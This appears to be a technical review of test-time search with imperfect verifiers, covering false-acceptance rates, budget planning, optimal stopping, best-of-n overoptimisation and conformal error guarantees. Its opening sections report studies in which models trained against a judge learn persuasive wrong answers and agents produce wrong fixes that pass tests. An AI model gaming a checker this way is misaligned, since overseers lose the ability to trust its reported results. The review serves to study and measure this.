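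Models seem to learn persuasive mistakes easily. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained three models to win a model judge's approval, then used the original judge to check their wrong answers. After one round of training, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted (f) had risen from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion. The number of wrong answers barely changed. A low initial f gave no protection, since the judge that started with the lowest f ended with the highest.

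These results don't carry over directly to a search with a fixed model. Training changes the model's weights, so a trick that works on one task can spread to every later one. A repair loop leaves the weights unchanged, and anything the generator learns from the feedback is usually lost when the task ends. In independent sampling, no attempt uses feedback from earlier ones. However, a fixed model that can read the tests may find a weakness by reasoning, without thousands of rewarded attempts.

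Random errors also do more harm in a search than in training. They largely average out over many training examples, but a search that stops at the first accepted answer will end with a wrong one after a single false acceptance. An operator therefore has to worry about both random errors, which extra samples will eventually hit, and exploitable errors, which feedback helps the generator find.

The generator may also have learned habits during its own training. Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed their tasks' tests, taken from the data used to train an open coding agent. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. An agent trained on such examples may more often produce wrong fixes that pass the tests, starting with its first attempt at a task.

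*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method can detect these problems from the checker's log alone. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 10% to 40%. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct then falls from 54% to 48%. The log shows only the rise in acceptance, and it would be the same if every accepted answer had been correct.

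The argument applies to search as well as to training. VRR-Stop estimates τ and f from votes alone, but it assumes that valid and invalid answers form two groups with different acceptance rates and that repeated votes are independent. Without such an assumption, the operator needs true labels for some accepted answers. If the system uses feedback, those answers should come from the loop itself, because f measured on first drafts may be much too low for answers that the generator has revised to pass.

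## How should a budget be set when the checker is known to err?

An operator who knows p, τ and f can predict what results a given budget will produce. Operators usually learn these values from a labelled pilot, in which they sample answers to a small set of tasks, run the checker on them, and use the oracle to find out which are correct. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses such a pilot to choose which models to sample from, how many answers to draw, and how many checks to run on each answer or how strict the check should be.

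### From a pilot to a plan

SPLIT first estimates how difficult the tasks are. It counts the correct answers among the 8 to 64 sampled for each pilot task, then fits a distribution of p across tasks. The fit corrects for small samples. For example, if p followed a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1.35, whose average is 27%, a task with no correct answer in eight tries would get an estimate of 5% instead of zero.

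If several generators are available, SPLIT also estimates how often they fail on the same tasks. On 38 of the 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each succeed less than 5% of the time, so combining them helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Assuming independence predicts a gain of 5 percentage points from mixing the two. SPLIT predicted 2.4, and the actual gain was 1.6.

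The next step is to estimate τ, f, and how consistent repeated verdicts on the same answer are. One version of SPLIT uses average rates for all tasks, and another lets the rates vary with difficulty. SPLIT can choose between the two by fitting both to half of each task's pilot answers and keeping the one that better predicts the result for all the pilot answers.

Finally, SPLIT lists the combinations that the budget allows, predicts the success rate of each by averaging the success formula over the fitted tasks, and picks the one with the highest rate. Suppose the budget is 16 units per task, and each answer and each judge call uses one unit. The generator has p = 0.3, the judge has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and a majority of judge calls decides whether an answer passes.

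| Calls per answer | Answers drawn | Success if calls err independently | Success if every call repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 4 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 2 | 47% | 41% |
| 9 | 1 | 30% | 27% |

The best plan is to make three calls per answer if the calls err independently and one call if they don't. An operator who measured only τ and f could not tell which case applied.

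### A fixed split between solving and checking

A rule of thumb would take less work than a pilot, and Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) derived one in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems and a fine-tuned copy checked the solutions by reasoning about them. A check could be twice as long as a solution, so S solutions with V checks each took S(1 + 2V) units of computation. They tried up to 128 solutions and 128 checks per solution, and found the best combination for each total budget C. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the computation, an operator following this rule would generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often.

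At small budgets, majority voting without checks worked better than checking. Generating one solution and checking it 32 times takes as much computation as generating 65 solutions for a majority vote. In the main experiment, checking needed eight times as much computation as voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8 points. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checking needed 4 times as much to match voting and 16 times as much to gain 2.5 points. Checking helped most on hard problems.

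These ratios depend heavily on the checker. Fine-tuning the checker reduced the computation needed to reach the same accuracy by a factor of up to 16. The exponents come from small models from 2024, and there is little reason to expect them to hold for a different judge or for unit tests.

### How close do the plans come to the best choice?

Iyengar compared SPLIT with fixed rules on public data from 26 models and six kinds of real checker, plus a simulated one. SPLIT used half the tasks in a benchmark as the pilot, usually with 32 answers per task, to choose a plan for each budget. Iyengar then tested the plan on the other half. Regret is the gap in success rate between the chosen plan and the best plan in hindsight.

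The table gives the average regret in percentage points. The exponent rule is adapted from Singhi and colleagues, who studied only a single generator that checked its own work.

| Problem | SPLIT | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated checker | 0.54 | 11.95 (exponent rule) | 19.81 (most accurate model for its price) |
| CodeContests, simulated checker | 0.82 | 0.78 (exponent rule) | 5.31 (most accurate model for its price) |
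| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 (strongest model) | 3.74 (most accurate model for its price) |
| MATH-500, model judges | 0.06 | 0.05 (exponent rule) | 1.69 (nine calls per answer) |
| GPQA, model judges | 0.02 | 1.20 (exponent rule) | 3.84 (nine calls per answer) |
| SWE-bench Verified, model judge | 0.33 | 2.62 (threshold of 0.5) | 3.58 (no check) |

SPLIT's regret ranged from 0.02 to 0.82 points, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on some problem. For example, a single judge call per answer was almost ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA, where extra calls help.

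The large gap on MATH is less impressive than it looks, because any sensible operator would have switched to the smaller model, as SPLIT did. The exponent rule and the strongest-model rule both required Llama-3-70B, which cost about eight units per answer. With a budget of four units, they produced no answers and scored zero, while SPLIT drew three answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. On CodeContests with real tests, SPLIT's lead over the strongest-model rule was not statistically significant, and the strongest-model rule scored about half a point higher than SPLIT if a token had the same price for every model.

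SPLIT's low regret also depends on using a suitable version. On SWE-bench Verified, the version with average error rates had a regret of 2.36 points, nearly as high as the fixed threshold's. Selecting automatically between the two versions gave a regret of 0.56 points.

The plans can be good even if the forecasts are poor, because only the ranking of the plans matters. Let e be a plan's predicted success minus its true success. SPLIT picks a plan only if its prediction is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, so

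regret ≤ e(chosen plan) − e(best plan).

If easy pilot tasks make every prediction 10 points too high, the errors cancel when the predictions are compared, and regret is zero. On MATH, the largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, about 20 times the regret.

An operator who needs a forecast has reason to be more careful, because SPLIT does not always predict better than a power law fitted to the pilot. With the simulated checker, SPLIT's predictions for up to 8,192 answers were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for the power law, whose predictions kept rising past the precision ceiling. But the power law was better at predicting coverage. It was also better at predicting the success of the highest-scoring patch on SWE-bench Verified, where SPLIT's average error was about twice the power law's.

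### Counting wrong answers in the plan

SPLIT maximises the share of tasks that end with a correct answer, so a wrong answer counts the same as no answer. This explains its choices on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, it used no check, because applying the judge at a threshold of 0.5 would have cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. With two attempts it chose a lenient threshold, and with four or more a stricter one.

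If wrong patches are harmful, the check may be worthwhile even with one attempt. Without it, 67.5% of issues get a wrong patch. If the check rejected half of these (an invented figure), the operator would lose 7.4 right patches per 100 issues and avoid about 34 wrong ones. That would be worthwhile if a wrong patch does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right one does good.

The same pilot can support a plan that includes this penalty. On a single task, the chance that N draws end with a wrong answer is

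(f(1 − p)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The operator can multiply this by the penalty, subtract it from the predicted success, and choose the plan with the highest result.

Regret also doesn't account for options left out of the comparison. The SWE-bench plans were limited to three thresholds or no check. With 16 attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch would have solved 4.4 percentage points more of the issues than the best of those thresholds.

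### Stopping early and moving the savings

SPLIT's basic plan draws every answer before choosing among those that pass. Iyengar also simulated stopping at the first pass on CodeContests, using each task's measured rates. The success rate stayed about the same, as the formula implies, and the system used 5–25% less of its budget. At the largest budget, 256 units per task, it solved 15.2% of tasks instead of 15.3% and used three-quarters of the budget.

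Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised success to 16.0%. A version that also revised which task and generator to try next beat the original plan by an average of 0.56 points across four budgets.

However, some of the saved draws come from searches that ended too soon. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks with a limit of ten draws, stopping at the first pass uses an average of 4.8 draws per task. The saved draws are enough to keep sampling on every unfinished task until an answer passes, but doing so adds almost five times as many wrong answers as right ones.

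Iyengar acknowledges that the re-planning method does not account for the risk that a false acceptance ends a task. The risk was small on CodeContests, where wrong programs rarely pass the public tests. With a less reliable checker, the reported success rate could rise even if most of the additional answers were wrong.

A penalty gives a simple test of which tasks deserve the savings. Another draw is worth making, ignoring its computation, only if

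p/(1 − p) × τ/f > penalty for a wrong answer / reward for a right one.

With τ = 1, f = 5% and a penalty equal to the reward, p must be above about 5%. The hard tasks in the example have p = 1%, which is too low.

Giving the hardest tasks the most attempts is therefore often a mistake, and can be even when the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If the operator assigns attempts in advance and any correct answer counts as a success, attempt number k + 1 on a task adds p(1 − p)^k to the expected number solved, where p is the generator's success rate on that task. This is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), so a tenth attempt is most useful on a task that the generator solves 10% of the time. Bae tested published rules that favour harder tasks, and gave them the true success rates. The best rule captured half or more of the possible improvement over equal allocation on easier sets of problems, but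 at most 13% on sets that the model mostly failed.

The operator must still work out which tasks are solvable. In Bae's experiments, a related model's past results stopped helping once their rank correlation with the true success rates fell to roughly 0.3–0.4. Difficulty ratings from much stronger models were barely good enough: for the weakest generators, their correlations were 0.36–0.40. Strong models can recognise a hard problem but seem poor at guessing what a weak model will get wrong. For unfamiliar tasks, Bae recommends trying the unsolved ones in turn.

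### Stopping when the score is high enough

When the checker gives a score, the operator can stop once another draw is unlikely to improve it by enough. Economists know this as the Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best one. Let v be the score of the next answer and c the price of drawing it, in the same units. The best rule is to stop once the highest score so far reaches the value z for which

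average of max(0, v − z) = c.

If v is an answer's rank among all the generator's answers to the question, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), then z = 1 − √(2c). When the price c is 0.005, z is 0.9, so the system stops at the first answer in the top 10%, after ten draws on average. This rule is stop-at-first-pass with a threshold that depends on the price.

In practice, the system doesn't know the distribution of scores for a new question. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) estimates the upper end of that distribution from the first few answers and keeps the stopping threshold cautiously high while the estimate is uncertain. In tests on 200 prompts with four generators and two reward models, the method needed 15–35% fewer answers than best-of-n for the same quality, but the paper measured quality only with the reward model's own scores.

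*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also measured correctness on mathematics problems. The method starts with three answers, assumes that scores are normally distributed, and updates its estimate after each draw. The next table compares it with best-of-32, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

| Generator | Accuracy, best-of-32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Average draws, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
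| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The savings were large and the losses small, so the reward model was a reasonable guide on these problems. With a smaller reward model, stopping early raised Llama's accuracy from 31% to 32%, though that difference could be chance. In Prakash (2026), *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models*, a master's thesis, a similar rule cut waiting time and estimated cost by 42–44% with comparable performance.

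Drawing one answer at a time can be slow. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, limit the system to two batches and use the time taken by the first to predict the delay from the second. If the best answer so far has rank u, a second batch of m answers improves the rank by an average of

(1 − u) − (1 − u^(m+1))/(m + 1).

The expected improvement from a second batch of four is about 0.066 when u = 0.8 and 0.005 when u = 0.95. The system draws the second batch only if this improvement is worth more than the predicted delay and computation, so it is more likely to stop when the server is busy. In simulations, this rule reached the same scores as best-of-n with less combined computation and waiting time.

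All these rules weigh the price of computation against the proxy score, and none penalizes accepting a wrong answer. That omission becomes more dangerous as computation gets cheaper. With the invented scorer described earlier, at a price of 0.005 per draw, the rule accepts the top 10% of answers, and 70% of those are right. At a price of 0.00005, it accepts only the top 1%, and just 20% of those are right.

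Ranks make scores comparable between questions, but they also hide whether any of the answers is good. An answer in the top 5% is probably still wrong if the generator almost never solves the question. Jacobson and colleagues note that, when scores measure correctness, the rank version optimises relative performance on each prompt, while using the scores directly would optimise average accuracy.

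### Limiting how hard the system selects

An operator who suspects that the highest scores are unreliable can make selection depend less on the scores. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns one, choosing each with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three answers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and λ is 5, the system returns them about 87%, 12% and 2% of the time.

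Khalaf and colleagues proposed another variant, best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many answers. They showed that it achieves a nearly optimal trade-off between a high proxy score and staying close to the generator's usual output. At the same average proxy score, its KL divergence is less than 0.007 nats above the optimum. But this trade-off uses the proxy score, so true quality can still fall when μ is too large.

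HedgeTune, from the same paper, uses labelled answers to set n, λ or μ:

1. Collect answers with both a proxy score and a true score.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 to 1.
3. Calculate how the average true score changes as the setting increases.
4. Choose the setting at which the change is zero.

For best-of-n, the third step uses

∫₀¹ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du,

where q(u) is the average true score at rank u. In the example of the scorer with the unreliable top 1%, this leads to 11 draws, where accuracy peaks at 67%. The method relies on there being a single peak, which is not always the case. A safer approach is to calculate the expected true score for every affordable n and pick the highest, which needs no more labels.

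Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods in the experiment where the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of answers to one prompt. HedgeTune found the peak for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. They also ran a more realistic test with small reward models, using 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In that test, a well-chosen λ kept soft best-of-n near its peak as n grew.

Soft best-of-n doesn't save computation, since the system still draws all n answers. If the true scores peak at 11 draws, stopping there takes less computation than drawing 1,000 and applying soft best-of-n to them. Both approaches need true scores for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a model judge or a reward model that takes more computation to run, but then the setting depends on how accurately that model scores answers.

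### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The pessimistic method from Yu and colleagues needs no correctness labels for its training. It takes the reward model's internal representation of an answer and trains a smaller network to predict it, using ordinary answers from the generator. The prediction error tends to be large for answers unlike those in training, so the system subtracts it from the reward:

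adjusted score = reward − w × prediction error.

The table shows accuracy with 512 draws from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, but on the two harder ones it worked better without the reward model. At 512 draws, the reward made wrong answers more likely to be selected on those two. A small labelled pilot would have shown an operator that it was better to ignore the reward.

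One example suggests that answer format contributed to the gains. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, even though it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place, and a short, correct solution in the right format rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy on GSM8K rises steadily with more draws, but the small loss that remained with the penalty contradicts this.

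Choosing the weight w for a new task still requires labels. With the reward and the error on a common scale, giving the penalty 60–80% of the weight worked best on GSM8K, and giving it 20% barely helped. A better predictor didn't always help, because one that could reproduce unfamiliar answers no longer flagged them. The penalty may also reject correct but unusual solutions, which would matter most on problems that the generator rarely solves.

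### What a pilot cannot fix

Labelling errors in a pilot can make the checker look more reliable than it is. Suppose half of 1,000 pilot answers are right and all of these pass the checker, as do 150 of the 500 wrong answers. If the oracle mislabels 75 of those 150 as correct, the operator counts 575 correct answers and 425 wrong ones, of which 75 passed. The measured f is then 18% instead of 30%, and the measured precision is 88% instead of 77%. Labelling more answers with the same oracle would make the operator more confident in these figures without correcting them.

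A pilot can also miss rare errors. If none of 100 wrong answers in the pilot passes the checker, f could still be as high as 3%, since the chance of seeing no false acceptances at that rate is about 5%. On a task with p = 0.01 and τ = 1, an f of 3% means that only about a quarter of accepted answers are right. False acceptances also tend to cluster in a few tasks with weak tests. If 5% of tasks have weak tests, a pilot of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of including none of them, however many answers the operator samples per task.

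For best-of-n, the important errors are at the top of the ranking. A random sample of 50 labelled answers has a 61% chance of containing none from the top 1%, in which case HedgeTune could not detect the decline in the example above. Scoring doesn't require labels, so the operator can score thousands of answers and label the highest-ranked ones.

The measurements also go out of date. Because f tends to rise with the strength of the generator, an old pilot may understate it just when a new model makes the system look better. Iyengar studied a related problem using 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified. When small pilots contained only the oldest systems, every forecasting method badly underestimated how many issues the later ones would solve. Changing the mix of tasks or adding a feedback loop can have the same effect, so a new pilot is needed after each of these changes.

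## Can a stopping rule guarantee how often accepted answers are wrong?

A stopping rule can guarantee that wrong acceptances stay below a chosen limit on average, if the operator has labelled records of whole searches and new searches resemble them. It does this by ending more searches without an answer, so with a weak checker it may return almost nothing. A plan based on a pilot predicts an error rate but doesn't guarantee one.

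### Repeated looks at one threshold

Suppose a checker passes 1% of wrong answers (f = 0.01), and the generator can't solve the task at all. The chance of a false acceptance is 1% if the system draws one answer, but rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, if it draws up to 100 independent answers.

On a mix of easy and hard tasks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows with the number of draws. An operator who tested the checker on single answers would not expect this increase.

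The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error among the draws. To limit the chance of any false acceptance to at most 1% over 100 draws, the operator can allow 0.01% per draw. This works even if the draws depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But it requires a checker with an adjustable threshold and the right value of f for each draw, and f may change during a search if the generator receives the verdicts.

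Hegazy and colleagues turn this idea into a complete stopping rule that limits the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. A run that returns nothing counts as zero error, so if the system returns at most one answer per run, the rate is the share of all runs that end with a wrong answer. This can be much lower than the share of returned answers that are wrong. With a 10% limit, a system that answers in only 20% of runs could still get half of its answers wrong.

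### E-values as bets

The rule tests the claim that the current answer is wrong. An e-value measures the evidence against this claim as the payout from a $1 bet against it. The odds are set so that if the claim is true, the payout averages at most $1. The chance that a wrong answer produces a payout of $500 or more is therefore at most 1 in 500, because a higher chance would push the average above $1.

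The odds come from labelled past runs. Suppose the system is in round 7, and past runs produced 99 wrong answers in their seventh round. A bettor sees the scores of those 99 answers and the current answer in random order, without knowing which is which. If the current answer is also wrong, nothing distinguishes its score from the others, so the bettor has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking it out. The bettor spreads $1 over the 100 scores and receives 100 times the amount placed on the current answer's score.

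The best strategy is to bet in proportion to L, the number of times more common a score is among right answers than among wrong ones. This is the slope of the ROC curve at that score. With m past wrong answers, the payout is

e-value = (m + 1) × L(current) / (L(current) + sum of L over the m past wrong answers).

Since L averages 1 over wrong answers, the 99 past values add up to about 99. If the current score has L = 20, the e-value is 100 × 20/119, or about 17. In practice, the system has to estimate L from past runs. A poor estimate makes large e-values rarer for right answers, but the e-value still averages at most 1 over wrong answers. The e-value can never exceed m + 1, so having few past runs also limits how strong the evidence can be.

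### Spending an error budget

The system then divides the allowed error among the rounds. If a run has up to 50 rounds and the limit is 10%, an equal split allows 0.2% per round, so the system accepts an answer only if its e-value is at least 500. The chance of a wrong acceptance is then at most 0.2% in each round and 10% over the run.

The generator can use the checker's verdicts in any way within a run. In each round, the e-value compares the current score with those of wrong answers from the same round of past runs, in which the generator had the same opportunity to adapt. The chances can be added up even if the rounds aren't independent.

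If the system may return several answers, it can accept k of them when each has an e-value of at least 500/k. The threshold falls as k grows because one wrong answer among ten counts as only a tenth of an error.

For a single answer, though, 500 is a very high threshold. The strict checker in the earlier comparison of stop-at-first-pass and best-of-n has a slope of at most 10, so even with many past runs its e-values would stay at about 10 or below, and the system would never accept an answer.

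### Loosening the rule with labelled runs

Hegazy and colleagues therefore multiply the spending by a factor λ. If λ is 10, the required e-value falls from 500 to 50. To choose λ, they replay the rule on a second set of labelled runs and look for the largest value that keeps the error low enough.

The calculation has to allow for the new run, whose errors are unknown. In the simplest version, the operator counts the new run as a complete failure:

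(total error over n past runs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 100 past runs and a limit of 10%, at most nine of them may end with a wrong answer.

This simple version assumes that a looser rule always makes at least as many errors as a stricter one, which isn't true here. The same run might accept a wrong answer in round 20 with λ = 5 but a right answer in round 8 with λ = 10. Hegazy and colleagues solve this by keeping only the values of λ that would be safe whatever errors the new run makes, then choosing the largest. If no value qualifies, the system accepts nothing.

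Once λ is above 1, the betting argument alone no longer limits the error, and the guarantee depends entirely on the calibration runs. E-values remain useful because they put scores from different rounds on a common scale.

Hegazy and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is then at most the chosen limit, averaged over both the labelled runs and the new run. An unlucky set of labelled runs can still lead to a rule that exceeds the limit. The proof allows the generator to adapt within a run but not across runs, because a generator that learned from earlier runs would gradually stop resembling the one in the labelled data.

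### Tests on artificial data and protein design

In the first test, which was artificial, a generator moved around a plane for 50 rounds, favouring places with high checker scores. An answer was correct if it lay closer to a hidden target than to any of nine other points. At first the checker added a bonus to scores near the target, but the bonus gradually shifted to a neighbouring point, so high scores became misleading.

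Each of 20 repetitions used 100 labelled runs to construct e-values, 500 to choose λ and 350 to measure the result. The mean error was 8.2%, against a limit of 10%. A simpler way of handling non-monotone errors gave 8.5%. Without the λ adjustment, the error was far below the limit because the rule accepted so few answers. Accepting only one answer required an e-value of 500, but no e-value could exceed 101 with only 100 past runs.

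The second test was more realistic. In each of a run's 30 rounds, a generator designed eight protein backbones around a fixed functional fragment, called a motif. Another model proposed eight amino-acid sequences for each backbone, and ESMFold predicted how all 64 would fold. The checker combined ESMFold's confidence with the distance between the predicted and intended structures, using weights the researchers chose by judgement. From the second round onwards, half of the new backbones started from a partly finished version of the previous winner, so the search kept building on designs that the checker had scored highly.

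Hegazy and colleagues collected 300 labelled runs for each of two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina. They held out one run at a time, used 199 of the others for e-values and 100 for calibration, and tested error limits from 5% to 20%. Looser limits produced more designs and a higher measured error. The error was similar whether the system could return one, five or ten designs.

The oracle, AlphaFold 3, is also a prediction model and may make some of the same mistakes as ESMFold. The guarantee therefore covers only whether a design passes AlphaFold 3's check, not whether the protein would fold correctly in a laboratory. The 300 runs also covered only ten motifs, with 30 combinations of scaffold lengths for each, so every held-out run shared its motif with 29 others. An operator designing proteins around a new motif couldn't rely on the same error rate.

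### Stopping a chain of reasoning early

The same problem of repeated looks arises when a system checks a model's confidence after every reasoning step. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) calibrates two thresholds for this case. The system stops at the upper threshold because the model seems confident enough, and at the lower one because its confidence is rising too slowly for the question to look solvable. The lower threshold saved the most computation when many questions were too hard for the model.

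They calibrate the complete rule, from the first step to the stop, which accounts for the repeated looks. The upper limit applies to the share of all questions on which the system stops confidently and is wrong. As with the false discovery rate, a large share of the confident answers can still be wrong if there are few of them.

The method adds a safety margin to allow for the small number of labelled questions. In tests with Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 50 labelled questions were enough to keep the measured error below the limit across 40 random splits. Without the margin, many splits exceeded the limit. The theory assumes that errors change in one direction as each threshold moves and that adding the lower threshold doesn't increase the errors at the upper one. Both assumptions are plausible but hard to confirm with 50 questions.

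### Certifying a programming agent

*CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a competitive programming agent succeeds before it submits a wrong program. The agent can revise its program up to five times, using test results and lessons from older problems. The researchers stopped it from storing new lessons during calibration and testing so that the runs stayed comparable.

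Calibration on 166 problems gave 90% confidence that at least 79.5% of runs would avoid a wrong submission over five steps and that at most 54.1% would still be unfinished. A run that neither submits a wrong program nor stays unfinished has succeeded, so the success rate is at least 79.5% − 54.1% = 25.4%. The certified minimum for the agent without the added tools was 3.6%.

The 25.4% is lower than it needs to be because the calculation treats every run as if it could make a wrong submission at each of the five steps, even though a run that succeeds early stops there. If the bounds were the same at every step, the earlier success formula would give about 42% from the same figures. On a later set of 167 problems, the agent solved 48.5% with a single submission.

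The agent's extra tests serve as a second checker. Several simple, slow programs vote on the expected output for each new input. Of 117 programs that had passed the public tests, 51 were wrong. The new tests caught 40 of these but also rejected 19 of the 66 correct programs. This cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 44% to 19%, which is still well above most error limits an operator would choose.

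### Guarantees about the wrong quantity

Some methods have guarantees that hold however often the operator checks the results, but those guarantees don't cover whether the answers are correct. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop sampling for a majority vote. It controls the chance of wrongly certifying an answer as the model's most common one, but the most common answer can still be incorrect.

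*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a model that keeps learning while in use, such as a hospital's question-answering system. Its stopping rule limits the share of released answers that fail a checker, with a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The model doesn't have to stay fixed, because the rule updates its evidence after every answer.

The method requires the checker's verdict in every round and treats it as the truth. It is most useful when verdicts arrive after release, because if they arrived before, the system could withhold every answer that fails. The same approach could control true errors if oracle labels arrived after each answer, but in most searches they don't.

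### Guarantees through abstention

An operator who wants to limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong can ask for a stronger guarantee. The method tests different score thresholds on labelled answers and certifies a threshold only if there is, for example, 90% confidence that the share of wrong answers above it is below the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the system accepts no answers.

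Balaji (2026) points out in *Certified by Abstention* that the 90% confidence in this kind of guarantee applies to all the calibration sets an operator might have collected, including those that lead to no certificate. If the method issues a wrong certificate with probability at most δ and issues any certificate with probability P, an issued certificate can be wrong with probability as high as δ/P. When P is below δ, every certificate could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

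This happened in a simulation where the true error rates were known. The method issued a certificate for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, so an operator who received one would have had little reason to trust it. Most failures were mild, with error rates typically 4–12% above the limit in relative terms.

The method abstains so often because it needs many labelled answers. Suppose at most 10% of accepted answers may be wrong, and the method tests 20 thresholds. To keep its total chance of failure at 10%, it can allow a 0.5% chance per threshold. If 10% of accepted answers were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no errors 0.52% of the time, which is slightly too often. The method therefore needs at least 51 labelled accepted answers, and more if any of them is wrong.

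The next table gives the smallest possible sample sizes, assuming the samples contain no errors. The first column of sample sizes is for the average guarantee from Hegazy and colleagues and counts whole calibration runs. The other two count labelled answers above the threshold.

| Error limit | Average guarantee, runs | 90% confidence, one threshold | 90% confidence, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
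| 20% | 4 | 11 | 24 |
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 51 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 104 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 528 |

Balaji also tested seven small open models on GSM8K, with 67 to 158 calibration problems each. When the error limit was three-quarters of a model's ordinary error rate, the standard method issued a certificate for 10% of calibration sets and accepted an average of 5% of answers. Choosing the thresholds in advance and testing them in a fixed order raised these figures to 28% and 16%, but this method still rejected most answers from models that are usually right.

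A low error rate can be of little use if the system rarely answers. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) jointly certify the share of accepted answers that are wrong, a minimum acceptance rate, and the net value after a penalty for abstaining. If no threshold meets the error and acceptance requirements, the method reports that the task is infeasible. They tested it on image recognition, where labels are plentiful, so the requirements may be harder to meet in searches where oracle labels are scarce.

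### What no method can guarantee

Some limits apply to every method. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of inputs, and the operator wants at most a share α of accepted answers to be wrong. If the system accepts a share a of the inputs, at most αa of all inputs are accepted errors. The remaining errors must be among the 1 − a that it rejects, so μ ≤ αa + (1 − a), which gives

share rejected ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

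Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this bound to check whether a target error rate is realistic before calibration. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate at finding names in text must abstain on at least 35.6% of inputs to keep the error rate among its accepted answers to 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to a search over many samples. If the generator can't produce a right answer within the budget on 40% of tasks, a system that allows at most 10% of its accepted answers to be wrong must leave at least a third of the tasks unanswered, whichever checker it uses.

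An imperfect checker raises this minimum. If its scores contain no information about correctness, accepted answers are wrong as often as all the others, so when μ is above α, the only valid choice is to reject everything. A moderately informative checker can also force a rule to reject everything. With p = 0.2 on every task, the strict checker from the earlier example can't raise precision above 71%, so at least 29% of accepted answers are wrong at any threshold. A rule that limits this share to 10% must accept nothing, while a rule that limits wrong accepted answers to 10% of all runs could still answer about 35% of the tasks, with 29% of those answers wrong. Operators should therefore check which share each guarantee limits before comparing two methods.

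### When new runs differ from the labelled ones

All the guarantees based on past labels assume that new tasks and runs come from the same source as the labelled ones. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on GSM8K to other benchmarks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 combinations of model, score and benchmark where the new task was harder than the limit allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. Accepted answers were typically wrong almost as often as answers to the new task overall.

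Kotte found similar failures when moving thresholds between datasets, with the limit exceeded in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that received the true label after every answer certified none of the 16, yet it still answered 65–97% of inputs on data where the limit was achievable. Continuous labelling can thus remove the need to assume that future data will resemble past data, but it requires the oracle that the checker was meant to replace.

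Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set is also a change of this kind. Balaji calibrated thresholds on single answers, then applied them to the highest-scoring of 32 answers. In three of four cases, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the limit. Calibrating on best-of-32 answers restores the guarantee, but the system then accepted 0.5% of answers or fewer in three of the four cases.

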